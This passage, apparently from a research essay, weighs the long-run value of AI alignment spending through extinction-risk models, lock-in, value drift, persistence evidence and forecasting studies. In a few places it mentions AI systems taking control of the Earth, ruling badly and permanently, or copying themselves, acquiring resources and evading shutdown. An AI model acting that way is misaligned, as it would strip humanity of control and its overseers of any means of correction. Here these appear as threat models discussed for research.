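| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

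Thorstad compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

This dispute matters much less with a thousand-year cut-off. If the time of perils hypothesis is right and the risk becomes very low from next century, removing all of this century's risk gains 2,000*v* over an unlimited future but only about 2*v* over the first ten centuries. If the risk stays at 20%, the gain over those ten centuries is 0.89*v*. Someone who stops counting at the year 3026 can therefore leave the hypothesis undecided, and their estimate of the gain will be wrong by little more than a factor of two at most.

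A brief return of the danger would not matter much either. Muñoz Morán adds a second dangerous period, or "great filter", some centuries after the first. He estimates that this reduces value by about 25%, though his figures show a loss of only 18% for an intervention whose effects last five years. If a later century carries a 20% risk, humanity still has an 80% chance of surviving it and enjoying whatever follows, so the hypothesis fails only if such dangers keep coming back.

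### Would the danger really pass?

People who think extinction is likely this century usually blame new technology. Later technology will probably be more powerful, so Thorstad asks why we should expect the risk to fall at all. In the 2,000*v* example, the risk has to fall by a factor of 2,000.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details and that the likely improvements are too small. If all countries united, for example, each government would have to consider everyone's safety, not just its own citizens'. But even in a country with only 5% of the world's population, the government would then consider just 20 times as many people, and at least two countries already have over 15%. More patient institutions would help too, though voters may reject governments much more patient than they are.

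Thorstad takes economic growth more seriously as a reason to expect risk to fall. Aschenbrenner's model implies that as people become richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they spend more on safety. In the model, risk first rises and then falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model ties danger to consumption, while the dangers from AI and engineered diseases come from technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. Even if heavy spending on safety would be best for the world, each country would prefer to let others pay.

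Space settlement would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. A few colonists on Mars would do little to protect humanity from an AI system that had taken control of the Earth. Settlements in distant star systems might be safer, but they would take many millennia to build.

These objections make a sudden, permanent fall in risk look doubtful, but they don't cover the mechanism most relevant to AI alignment, which is that AI itself might end the danger. A single entity might, for example, gain control of civilisation and manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside in a footnote.

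The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Time of perils* reproduces the researcher Carl Shulman's list of reasons to expect the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, local production to help societies recover from disruption, and aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI "and many other things". He also suggests AI police systems could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

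Aligned AI would bring this about only if it were capable of solving the other problems, the people in charge used it for that purpose, and the protection lasted. Obedience to its developers would not be enough, since two rival states with perfectly obedient AI systems could still fight a war. A single system powerful enough to prevent all wars could also keep a bad government in power for ever.

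*Charting the precipice* (2023), a report by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, divides the argument into 18 premises about the present danger, AI's ability to remove it, the value of the resulting future and the moral theory behind the calculation. The report also lists ways aligned AI might fail to bring safety. For example, AI might raise incomes without making anyone safer, or advance bioengineering faster than defences against it.

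Rethink Priorities assigns no numbers to the premises but considers it reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability. If the eighteen premises were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 15%. At 75% each, it would be 0.6%. But the premises are not independent, and Rethink Priorities warns that some may be unnecessary.

The hypothesis matters even if it is unlikely. If it has a 10% chance of being true, and safety would begin next century, it adds 200*v* to the expected gain from removing this century's risk. A 0.05% chance would still add *v*, the whole gain under constant risk. Critics therefore have to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely or reject the rule that lets an unlikely case dominate the expected value.

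### Three mistakes in published estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that earlier writers reached their very large expected values by confusing risk over the whole future with risk in a single century, ignoring other catastrophes, and assuming that the population would stay as large as the available resources allow.

Thorstad illustrates the confusion about periods with an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If one billion people live on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there will be about 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10⁸ lives. Thorstad replies that this holds only if the reduction is in the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk would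 have to average less than about two in a million per century, which is roughly 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many longtermists expect this century.

This criticism depends on whether today's high risk is temporary, as the "time of perils" hypothesis claims. If humanity will be almost perfectly safe after this century, a 10⁻⁸ cut in this century's risk saves about 10⁸ lives in expectation. If the risk stays high, Bostrom's small reduction requires an enormous improvement in safety in later centuries, which nobody alive can control.

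To show the effect of ignoring other catastrophes, Thorstad reworks a well-known estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They suppose that $250 billion of spending on biosecurity reduces the risk of a biological extinction by 1% of its original level, with 10¹⁶ years of human life at stake. The table gives the cost of each year of life saved:

| Biological risk per century | Original estimate | With a total risk of 20% per century | The same, if the spending reduces only this century's biological risk |
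|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |

Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life. The original estimates for biosecurity are below that in most cases, but with both corrections they exceed it in every row. A lower total risk of 1% per century reduces the cost, but in the middle row each year of life still costs $1,800 to $5,000.

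The same corrections do less to weaken the case for spending on AI safety, because AI makes up a larger share of the total risk. In the middle row, biological extinction accounts for less than a thousandth of the 20% risk. On Ord's estimates, AI accounts for 60% of the total, so preventing AI catastrophes would remove most of the danger this century.

Population matters more for the AI grant. Its estimated benefits assume at least ten billion lives in each century, but birth rates are falling nearly everywhere, and many countries are already below the roughly two children per woman needed for a stable population. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the world settles at 1.66 births per woman. Only 20 to 30 billion more people would then ever be born, even without any catastrophe. Thorstad contrasts this with the philosopher MacAskill's estimate of 50 quadrillion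 people.

If there are 20 to 30 billion future lives, a 0.001% cut in extinction risk saves 200,000 to 300,000 of them. The $1 billion AI grant then costs between $3,300 and $5,000 per life saved, about the same as bednets. Over a thousand years, the population projection removes 70 to 80% of the grant's benefit, while a constant 20% risk per century of other catastrophes removes a little over half.

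Settling space doesn't automatically restore the large totals. In Tarsney's model, humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light after the first millennium, and a $1 million grant to reduce extinction risk beats ordinary charity if the later risk is below about 1.34% per century. Thorstad supposes instead that settlers spend 1,000 years building up each colony before moving on to a star five light-years away. This lowers the threshold to about 0.145% per century. At a risk of 1.34%, ordinary charity is then 500 times better than the grant.

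Nobody can predict birth rates centuries ahead with much confidence, and Thorstad invites readers to allow for this. People who expect large numbers of conscious computer programs can also point out that developers could design these programs to multiply. As with the time of perils, a small chance of a huge population dominates a sum with no time limit. It has much less influence on a thousand-year sum because the population has less time to grow.

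### Uncertainty about the risk itself

Assuming a constant annual risk of extinction gives implausible results over long periods. Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the 0.1% annual risk used in the Stern Review, a British government study of climate change. At that rate, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving a century, which Rendall finds believable, but less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years, which he considers far too low.

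He gives several reasons why the risk might not stay constant. Nuclear war remains possible for as long as the weapons exist, so the danger adds up every year. But humanity may have to survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people only once. Such AI may also turn out to be impossible, in which case it poses no danger. And a benevolent AI system with a permanent advantage over its rivals might remove the other threats.

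The true rate might also be lower than Stern's, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks is too high by a factor of at least ten. If we give equal odds to 0.1% and 0.01% a year, Weitzman's reasoning applies again, and humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 18%, the same as with a constant risk of 0.017% a year.

This kind of uncertainty weakens only part of Thorstad's argument. In his basic model, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *f* × *v* whatever the risk is, so averaging over different constant risks changes nothing. Uncertainty raises a project's expected value if we know that the project reduces the risk by a fixed amount, such as 0.001 percentage points. With equal odds that the risk is 20% or 0.1% per century, surviving this century is worth about 500*v* on average, compared with 5*v* if the risk is known to be 20%. But evidence that the risk will be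 low in every century is also evidence that it is low now, so there is probably less risk for a project to remove.

Rendall's case is stronger where present and future risks differ. He gives a probability of 5 or 10% to some development that ensures humanity's long-term survival. If the risk has a 5% chance of falling to 0.01% per century after this one, and otherwise stays at 20%, removing all of this century's risk gains about 101*v*, almost all of it from the 5% chance. When a commenter asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that the number was a subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low. Even 0.5% would give about 11*v*. With a thousand-year cut-off, however, the 5% chance raises the gain only from 0.89*v* to 0.95*v*.

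Another commenter says that critics of longtermism pay too little attention to uncertainty about their own models, and prefers Tarsney's approach. Tarsney considers many possible values for the rate of extinction or any other event that would cancel the benefit.

Rendall also points out that most catastrophes would leave survivors. A nuclear war might destroy civilisation without ending humanity, and the survivors and their descendants could live on for a very long time in better or worse conditions. Thorstad's models treat every existential catastrophe as extinction, so they don't cover permanent bad rule by AI systems. If those systems kept humanity alive, preventing their rule would improve lives that extinction might otherwise have cut short.

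### Fear of extinction and the will to prevent it

Thorstad's argument concerns what people should do about a high risk of extinction. Growiec and Prettner consider how people would respond to such a risk, and conclude that those who come to believe in it will become less willing to invest in preventing extinction. They call this the paradox of doom.

In their model, everyone faces a risk *m* of dying individually and a risk *M* of dying in human extinction in each period. A selfish person multiplies the value of next period's consumption by the chance of being alive to enjoy it, which is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). The two risks therefore give a selfish person equally good reasons to consume now.

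For someone who cares equally about all their descendants, births can make up for individual deaths. If *b* is the birth rate, the weight on the next period becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*). When births exactly replace deaths, this equals 1 − *M*. The risk of individual death, *m*, drops out, but the risk of extinction, *M*, remains because having more children doesn't protect a family from an event that kills everyone.

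If such a person's estimate of *M* rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, the weight on a benefit 50 years away falls from 0.95 to 0.61. All long-term investments become less attractive, including those that might reduce the danger. Growiec and Prettner warn that this could make extinction even more likely, and they suggest international agreements on AI safety as one way to make societies more patient.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception. If people believe that a measure will reduce the risk, such as pausing dangerous AI development or funding safety research, they can expect a lower *M* once it is in place and give the future more weight again. Since alignment spending is meant to reduce the risk, the paradox applies mainly to people who doubt that the spending works.

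In the basic model of constant risk, a project's value stays the same as the risk rises if the project removes a fixed fraction of this century's risk. Its value falls only if it removes a fixed amount, such as 0.001 percentage points.

The paradox is a theoretical result, and Growiec and Prettner do not test it against data on how people respond to hearing about extinction risks. It also fits poorly with their claim to explain why governments now spend so little on prevention. They say that politicians mostly act as though *M* were close to zero, but people who ignore the risk of extinction cannot be discounting the future because of it.

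## Whether effects last a thousand years

Discounting and the risk of extinction both reduce the weight of later years. But even a year with full weight adds nothing to the sum if the action no longer makes a difference by then. A grant might prevent a catastrophe in 2050 and still leave the year 5000 as it would have been, because a later event would have led to the same world either way.

It is easy to produce a lasting effect that benefits nobody, but hard to find one that is both lasting and important. Tarsney gives the example of burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, where it will probably stay for a million years. In Tarsney's 2019 draft, someone who shines a laser pointer at the sky changes which photons will cross some distant region of space in a billion years.

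### Tarsney's model

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Health programmes in poor countries yield 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year of life in full health. Pandemic research raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by *p*. He sets *p* at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the deliberately low figure based on humanity's total labour.

If the research succeeds, a civilisation exists in the year 3022 that would otherwise have died out. This difference lasts until the first nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether the research succeeded. A negative nullifying event is a later catastrophe that destroys the civilisation anyway. A positive one creates a new civilisation after humanity has died out, for example because another intelligent species evolves on Earth or settlers arrive from elsewhere in the universe.

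Nullifying events arrive at an average rate of *r* per year, so the chance that none has happened *t* years after 3022 is e^(−rt). For each year, the model multiplies *p* by the extra value of having a civilisation that year and by the chance that no nullifying event has happened yet. It then adds up the results for every year until time *T*, when intelligent life is no longer possible.

In the steady-state version, humanity never leaves the Solar System and every year has the same value, vₑ:

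EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ vₑ × e^(−rt) dt

Unless *r* is extremely small, this is very close to p × vₑ/r, because 1/*r* is the average wait for a nullifying event.

In the cubic-growth version, humanity also settles other stars:

EV = p × ∫₀ᵀ [vₑ + vₛ × n(s × t)] × e^(−rt) dt

Here vₛ is the yearly value of each settled star, *s* is the speed of settlement, and n(x) is the number of stars within distance *x* of Earth. Settlers spread in all directions, so the number of stars they reach grows roughly with the cube of time.

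Tarsney assumes six billion healthy years of life on Earth each year, slightly less than today's population would produce. He also assumes an average of 300 million people per settled star and an expansion that starts in 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light. On these figures, the settlers outnumber the people on Earth after about 600 years, when they have reached 20 stars. After 22,000 years, they have reached a million stars.

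### How low the rate has to be

With space settlement, the pandemic grant beats the health programmes if *r* is below about 0.000135 per year, which is equivalent to the threshold of 1.34% per century in Thorstad's comparison. At that rate, an effect has a half-life of ln 2/0.000135, or about 5,100 years, so the difference has an even chance of surviving that long after the first millennium.

Without space settlement, *r* has to be below 0.000000012 per year, which means a half-life of more than 58 million years. Multiplying 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ by six billion healthy years gives an expected gain of 0.00012 healthy years for each year that the difference lasts, so matching the 10,000 healthy years from the health programmes takes 83 million years.

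The next table gives the value of the pandemic grant as a multiple of the value of the health programmes:

| Nullifying events per year | Half-life | With space settlement | Without space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 years | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.001 | 690 years | 0.0003 | 0.000012 |
| 0.0001 | 6,900 years | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.00001 | 69,000 years | 33,000 | 0.0012 |
| 0.000001 | 690,000 years | 47 million | 0.012 |
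| 0.00000001 | 69 million years | 4.4 trillion | 1.2 |

Without settlement, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the effect last ten times as long, so it is ten times as valuable. With settlement, later years are also worth far more than earlier ones, so a tenfold fall in *r* multiplies the grant's value by about 10,000 over most of the middle of the table.

The steady-state threshold depends much more on the alternative use of the money than the cubic-growth threshold does. Tarsney's 2019 draft compares the pandemic grant with cash transfers to people in extreme poverty, which yield only 3,000 healthy years per $1 million. This lower benchmark raises the steady-state threshold in proportion, to 0.00000004 per year, but raises the cubic-growth threshold only from 0.000135 to 0.000182. The draft also assumes that an Earth-bound civilisation can last up to five billion years, compared with 500 million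 in the later version. This hardly affects the threshold, because a nullifying event will probably have happened long before either limit.

Tarsney thinks a rate of 0.000135 is towards the high end of plausible long-run rates, which strengthens the case for the pandemic grant. He expects positive nullifying events less than once in a million years, so any much higher rate has to come from catastrophes. If the 20% extinction risk per century in Thorstad's example continued for ever, *r* would be about 0.0022, and the grant would be worth about 1/50,000 as much as the health programmes.

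The value of *p* matters just as much to someone who doubts that humanity will settle space. In a summary of Tarsney's paper, Thornley reports that if the grant reduces existential risk by one in ten billion and the later civilisation produces a hundred times as much value as Earth does today, the steady-state threshold rises to about 0.006 per year, a half-life of 115 years. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI spending would cut risk by 0.001%, which works out to one in 100 million per $1 million. If that improvement carried through to 3022, it would give the same threshold of 0.006 with no increase in population.

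People who accept Greaves and MacAskill's estimate don't need effects to last for geological periods, but people who accept Tarsney's deliberately low estimate do, unless they also expect humanity to settle the stars.

Tarsney's sum starts at year 1,000, so a thousand-year cut-off excludes all of it. Even a 2,000-year cut-off would exclude almost all of it. At the cubic-growth threshold, years 1,000 to 2,000 supply only about one part in 40,000 of the total, and the largest yearly contribution comes about 22,000 years after the sum starts. Someone who stops counting at a thousand years therefore can't use the model to justify the grant and would have to rely on benefits that Tarsney leaves out.

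### Uncertainty about the rate

Nobody knows *r*. Tarsney estimates the lowest probabilities a reasonable person could give to the favourable cases, rather than offering a best guess. He suggests at least a 0.1% chance that humanity settles space if it survives the first millennium and, if it does settle space, at least a 0.1% chance that *r* is one in a million per year or lower.

Together, these give a one-in-a-million chance that the pandemic grant is worth at least 47 million times as much as the health programmes. That possibility alone makes the grant's expected value about 47 times theirs. As Tarsney acknowledges, the result depends on accepting very small probabilities.

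He also gives at least a 1% chance to faster settlement, at four-fifths of the speed of light. He gives at least a one-in-a-million chance to a much larger population, in which computers powered by the average star run the equivalent of 10²⁵ happy human lives at a time. With all these possibilities included, the grant is worth at least 160 billion times as much as the health programmes.

Choosing minimum probabilities requires judgement. Tarsney mentions an anonymous reviewer who might give the fastest settlement and the computer-run populations a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. He considers this overconfident, since both seem technically feasible, but admits that the evidence is inconclusive.

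Uncertainty about *r* strengthens the case for the grant much less if humanity stays in the Solar System. At Tarsney's low value of *p*, the grant is worth only six times as much as the health programmes, even with no nullifying events for 500 million years. Someone certain that humanity will never settle space would have to give this almost perfect stability at least a one-in-six chance before it could justify the grant by itself.

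### What the model leaves out

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry reviewed an earlier version of the paper as part of a critique-writing programme in 2022. They object that these averages include wonderful futures but not terrible ones. A settled star could have negative value if, for example, settlers took factory farming with them or ran computers full of suffering minds.

Tarsney assigns probabilities to futures at least as good as the one with 10²⁵ happy lives per star. In a footnote, he assumes that the remaining possibilities have an average value of at least zero. This is a strong assumption, because a terrible future on the same scale would outweigh an ordinary good one even if it were a trillion times less likely. A calculation that includes extremely good futures should include extremely bad ones too, although Friedman and colleagues don't think this would overturn his result, since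 the best futures may outweigh the worst.

Their other main criticism is that nullifying events in the model begin only after 3022, so the model in effect assumes that the grant makes a difference for the first thousand years. A sceptic who doubts that anyone can predictably affect the world 100 years from now will not accept this assumption.

Tarsney defines *p* as the change in humanity's chance of surviving until 3022, so *p* should already account for anything that might cancel the benefit before then. But his labour-based figure includes no separate estimate of how quickly a single grant's effects fade. To find out whether effects last a thousand years, we would need a model in which they can start to fade immediately.

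Friedman and colleagues also describe a kind of fading that nullifying events don't capture well. Suppose someone teaches a generation of leaders how to defuse nuclear crises. The training works, but those leaders retire and their successors never learn the lessons. No single event cancels the benefit, and keeping it would require new training every few years.

The effects of alignment work could fade in the same way. A method for making today's AI systems safe may not work on systems built differently, and new managers may let a company's safety rules lapse. Such work has a lasting effect only if it prevents a permanent disaster while it is in use, or if it leads to later methods that people would not otherwise have found.

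### Why both outcomes have to be stable

An alignment project makes a lasting difference only if its success would last and the failure it prevents would also have lasted. Extinction easily meets the second condition, but bad rule by AI systems may not, because someone might eventually overthrow or reform them.

If good arrangements break down at a constant rate of *a* per year and bad ones give way to good ones at a constant rate of *b*, the initial difference shrinks at the combined rate *a* + *b*. For example, if good arrangements last 10,000 years on average and bad ones last 200, the combined rate is 0.0001 + 0.005 = 0.0051 per year, and the difference halves about every 136 years. The stability of the good outcome hardly matters in this case, because the world would probably have recovered from the bad one within a few centuries anyway.

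Preventing extinction therefore has an advantage over improving a government or a set of values. The advantage disappears if AI can make bad governments or values permanent, which is why lock-in has become so important in arguments about the far future.

### How AI could make lock-in possible

Values, like regimes, can lock in. *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024) discusses MacAskill's view that values tend to be flexible early in their history and rigid later. For example, early Christians could have adopted various attitudes towards infanticide and male circumcision, but once a community settled on an attitude, it kept that attitude for well over a millennium.

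Political regimes rarely last a thousand years, because rulers die, their successors want different things, officials disobey, and later generations reinterpret the founders' instructions. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) could remove each of these weaknesses.

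One argument that effects could last a thousand years starts with digital storage. Copying lets digital information outlast its hardware, and people can correct errors by comparing copies in different places. A detailed record of an institution's goals could therefore survive for an extremely long time.

A written constitution can also survive for centuries while judges change what it means. An AI system that understands the original goals could apply them to new situations, and the institution could keep an unaltered copy of that system to check the decisions of later systems. AI workers could carry out those decisions without the ambitions or divided loyalties of human officials.

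The institution would still need protection from outsiders. If it had overwhelming military and economic power, it could prevent any rival from becoming strong enough to threaten it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

They conclude only that such an institution would be technically feasible, not that anyone will build one or that it would be desirable. The claim about storage is well supported, since error correction is already routine. The claim about faithful AI workers assumes that somebody has solved much of the alignment problem, because an institution that cannot control its AI systems cannot use them to preserve its goals. The claim about overwhelming power depends on politics, and competition between several AI powers might prevent any institution from gaining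 it.

MacAskill gives other possible causes of persistence in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Rulers might live indefinitely, either through far better medicine or as digital minds. People might be able to choose their successors' values in detail. Technological progress might slow once most useful inventions exist, which would remove a common source of political upheaval. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, the groups that first settle space might keep what they claim.

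A thousand-year calculation needs much less than trillions of years of stability or control of other star systems. An institution has at least a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years if its yearly risk of collapse stays below about 0.01%. A risk that low would be extraordinary for a government. Still, a sceptic could dismiss the longest estimates and take a thousand-year lock-in seriously.

### Why values may keep changing

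The opposing argument starts from value drift, the gradual change in what people or AI systems want. The values of a human or a present-day AI system are spread across many parts of the mind and change when those parts change. Companies keep retraining and replacing AI systems, so a system that respects people today may have successors that don't.

Human values drift too. Culture shapes them more than genes do, so an Aztec priest and a modern European could have very different values despite nearly the same biology. Moral attitudes have changed faster over the last century and a half as technological and economic change has sped up. After a few more centuries of such change, our descendants' values could seem as alien to us as those of a misaligned AI system.

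If so, the usual comparison between a future under bad AI values and one under good human values overstates the benefit of alignment, because the human values may not last. Someone who thinks human values would drift just as far from today's without AI should expect a much smaller difference between the two futures in the year 3026.

Defenders of human moral change reply that much of it, such as the abolition of slavery, has been progress, and that people achieved this progress partly by reasoning. If reasoning does improve human values, AI systems that reason well might improve theirs too. But if moral change is mostly an accident of circumstances, there is less reason to trust it in humans or in AI systems.

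Preventing extinction is still beneficial if human values drift, since people with strange values may live good lives. Changes in AI values could be more dangerous than changes in human values, because AI values may change much faster and a single hostile system with enough power might need to succeed only once.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe how an institution could protect its values from drift if it wanted to. The deeper disagreement with them is over whether it would want to. A government that never allowed its AI systems to change might fall behind rivals that kept improving theirs, and its leaders' goals might change before they finished building the safeguards. Drift is likely if many competing groups keep adapting, while lock-in becomes more likely if one group wins early and cares more about keeping its values than about further progress.

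### Would good values be the ones that lock in?

Persson and Savulescu accept that values can lock in but doubt that concern for the far future will be one of them. They argue that it would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, and that most people care much more about themselves, their families and the near future than about strangers a thousand years from now. Because MacAskill himself took a long time to accept longtermism, Persson and Savulescu see little hope that less motivated people will be easily persuaded.

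This is a strong objection to locking in good values by winning over the public. It is weaker against lock-in by force, because a small group that controlled powerful AI systems would not need everyone to share its ideals. It also gives no reason to think bad values are less likely to last, since loyalty to one's own nation or family already comes naturally to most people.

Persson and Savulescu add that good conditions are usually harder to maintain than bad ones. A living body or an ecosystem needs many parts to work together, and damage to any one part can ruin the whole. A good life requires a constant supply of food, shelter and medicine, and neglect is enough to make a life bad. Their argument suggests that good arrangements break down at a higher rate than bad ones recover.

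Locking in good values would also be risky, because nobody knows which of today's values are mistakes. A successful lock-in in the eighteenth century might have preserved slavery. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox" in which society has to lock in some institutions, such as those that protect tolerance, to prevent a more complete lock-in. Persson and Savulescu reply that tolerant institutions let intolerant groups grow and eventually take over. They propose moral enhancement, including biological changes that would make people less partial. If this worked, it might affect values for a long time, but later generations would have to continue the treatment or inherit its effects.

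### How long past choices have lasted

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff has produced some of the best evidence on whether political decisions last. He followed more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Policies that pass with 51% of the vote are probably similar, on average, to those that fail with 49%, so if the narrow winners are much more likely to be in force decades later, the vote itself is probably the cause.

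Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Many losing proposals did not simply become law a few years afterwards. He attributes much of this to people turning to other issues once a vote is over, which leaves the policy as it is even if the electorate would now choose differently.

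This counts against the view that nearly all political effects wash out within a few decades. It is also encouraging for AI governance, because a rule that passes narrowly now might still be in force long after its supporters have retired. But a state policy can easily survive when few people have a strong reason to attack it, whereas limits on AI development could cost companies and governments a lot, and attention to AI is unlikely to fade while the technology keeps changing.

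The results are compatible with very different forecasts for a thousand years. Just after the vote, the gap between passing and failing is 100 percentage points. If it shrinks by the same percentage each year and reaches 40 points after a century, it halves about every 76 years and is only 0.01 points after a thousand years. But Freitas-Groff found effects of over 40 points both 20 and 100 years after the vote, which suggests that much of the change comes early and the surviving policies then become quite stable. If those policies never changed again, the gap would still be 40 points after a thousand years. A century of data is not enough to determine which forecast is closer, and the states themselves may not exist in a thousand years.

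Economists have also looked for lasting effects of much older events. Melissa Dell studied the *mita*, a forced-labour system that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia from 1573 to 1812. She compared places on either side of its boundary and found that household consumption was about 25% lower in the former *mita* districts roughly two centuries after the system ended. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death were more antisemitic in the 1920s and 1930s, nearly 600 years later. The link was weaker in towns with more trade or immigration.

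Many such studies share a statistical problem. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in climate, income, religion and much else, so 500 towns may provide far less evidence than 500 independent observations would. Two unrelated features that both vary smoothly across a map can then appear strongly connected.

The economist Morgan Kelly tested how much this matters in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). He took 27 persistence studies from leading journals and replaced the historical cause in each with meaningless artificial data that varied smoothly across the map. In most of the studies, the artificial data often explained the modern outcome better than the real history did. A very strong statistical link between a medieval event and a modern outcome may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks. Kelly's result doesn't rule out lasting effects, and studies that compare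 places close to a sharp boundary are less exposed to the problem.

Even the sound studies tell us little about how long the effects of a typical action last. Researchers tend to study old events that they suspect had lasting effects, and events that left no trace attract no papers. The effects they find were also mostly unintended. For example, Spanish officials wanted labour for their mines, and lower household consumption in the twenty-first century was an unplanned result. The effect of an alignment grant would need to be lasting, beneficial and predictable. Tarsney suggests that the founders of family fortunes may have managed something similar over many generations, but he finds few other examples.

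### From a century to a millennium

Religions are the clearest cases of human choices that have lasted more than a thousand years, but they are a selected group, since most ancient sects have disappeared. They also survived by repeatedly persuading new generations, whereas an AI-based institution might last without persuading anyone. Past institutions are therefore a poor guide to how long AI-based ones would last, though a reasonable guide to how long ordinary laws, company policies and safety cultures would.

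The value of the $1 billion AI grant depends heavily on the chance of lock-in. Suppose the grant prevents bad rule by AI systems instead of extinction, and that each year of good rule in place of bad is worth as much as a year of human survival. If neither outcome locks in, and the difference between them fades with the 76-year half-life from the pessimistic reading of the referendum data, the benefit over a thousand years equals only about 109 years of the full difference. The grant then costs about $9,200 for the equivalent of each life saved, compared with $4,000 for bednets.

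If both outcomes would lock in for the whole millennium, the cost falls to $1,000. The grant matches bednets if the chance of this lock-in is about 16%. We can't tell from Freitas-Groff's data whether the chance is higher or lower, because AI systems have never enforced a state law.

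## How well the probabilities can be estimated

Besides the chance of lock-in, the calculation for the $1 billion AI grant depends on the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the share of that chance that the money removes. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers estimate the chance of one by asking people for their judgement. They have collected many such judgements and have begun to check the forecasters' predictions against events. They have much less evidence about how far the money would reduce the chance, so the 0.001% reduction remains an assumption however good the forecasts are.

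### Why forecasters disagree about this century

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The researchers picked both groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

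For eight weeks in April and May, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited new attention to AI risk from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap of about 20 points.

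The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

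Some evidence would move people's forecasts in opposite directions. Ten of the 22 participants thought that world economic growth above 15% in a single year would make catastrophe more likely, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight thought it would make catastrophe less likely, because it would show that people could control powerful AI. The other four would not have changed their forecasts.

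Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report a similar finding in *Why They Disagree*. They used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into chains of premises. On existential risk they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they differ over how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, and across the whole study the software had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of the conclusions. Still, if the dispute is about facts, evidence could in principle settle it, though the 2023 study suggests that little of that evidence will arrive by 2030.

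These disputes stem from different starting points. Most sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases where less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans came. They were also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary replies that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people chosen for their good predictions is a bad sign. Another points out that, in the concerned group's view, survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right.

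### What the thousand-year question covered

The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer on the thousand-year question, at 30% and 40%. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the chance that at least one of these outcomes would occur by the year 3023:

- people use AI to cause human extinction
- an AI system causes extinction intentionally
- an AI system causes extinction unintentionally
- misuse or misalignment of AI cuts the human population to less than half its 2023 level
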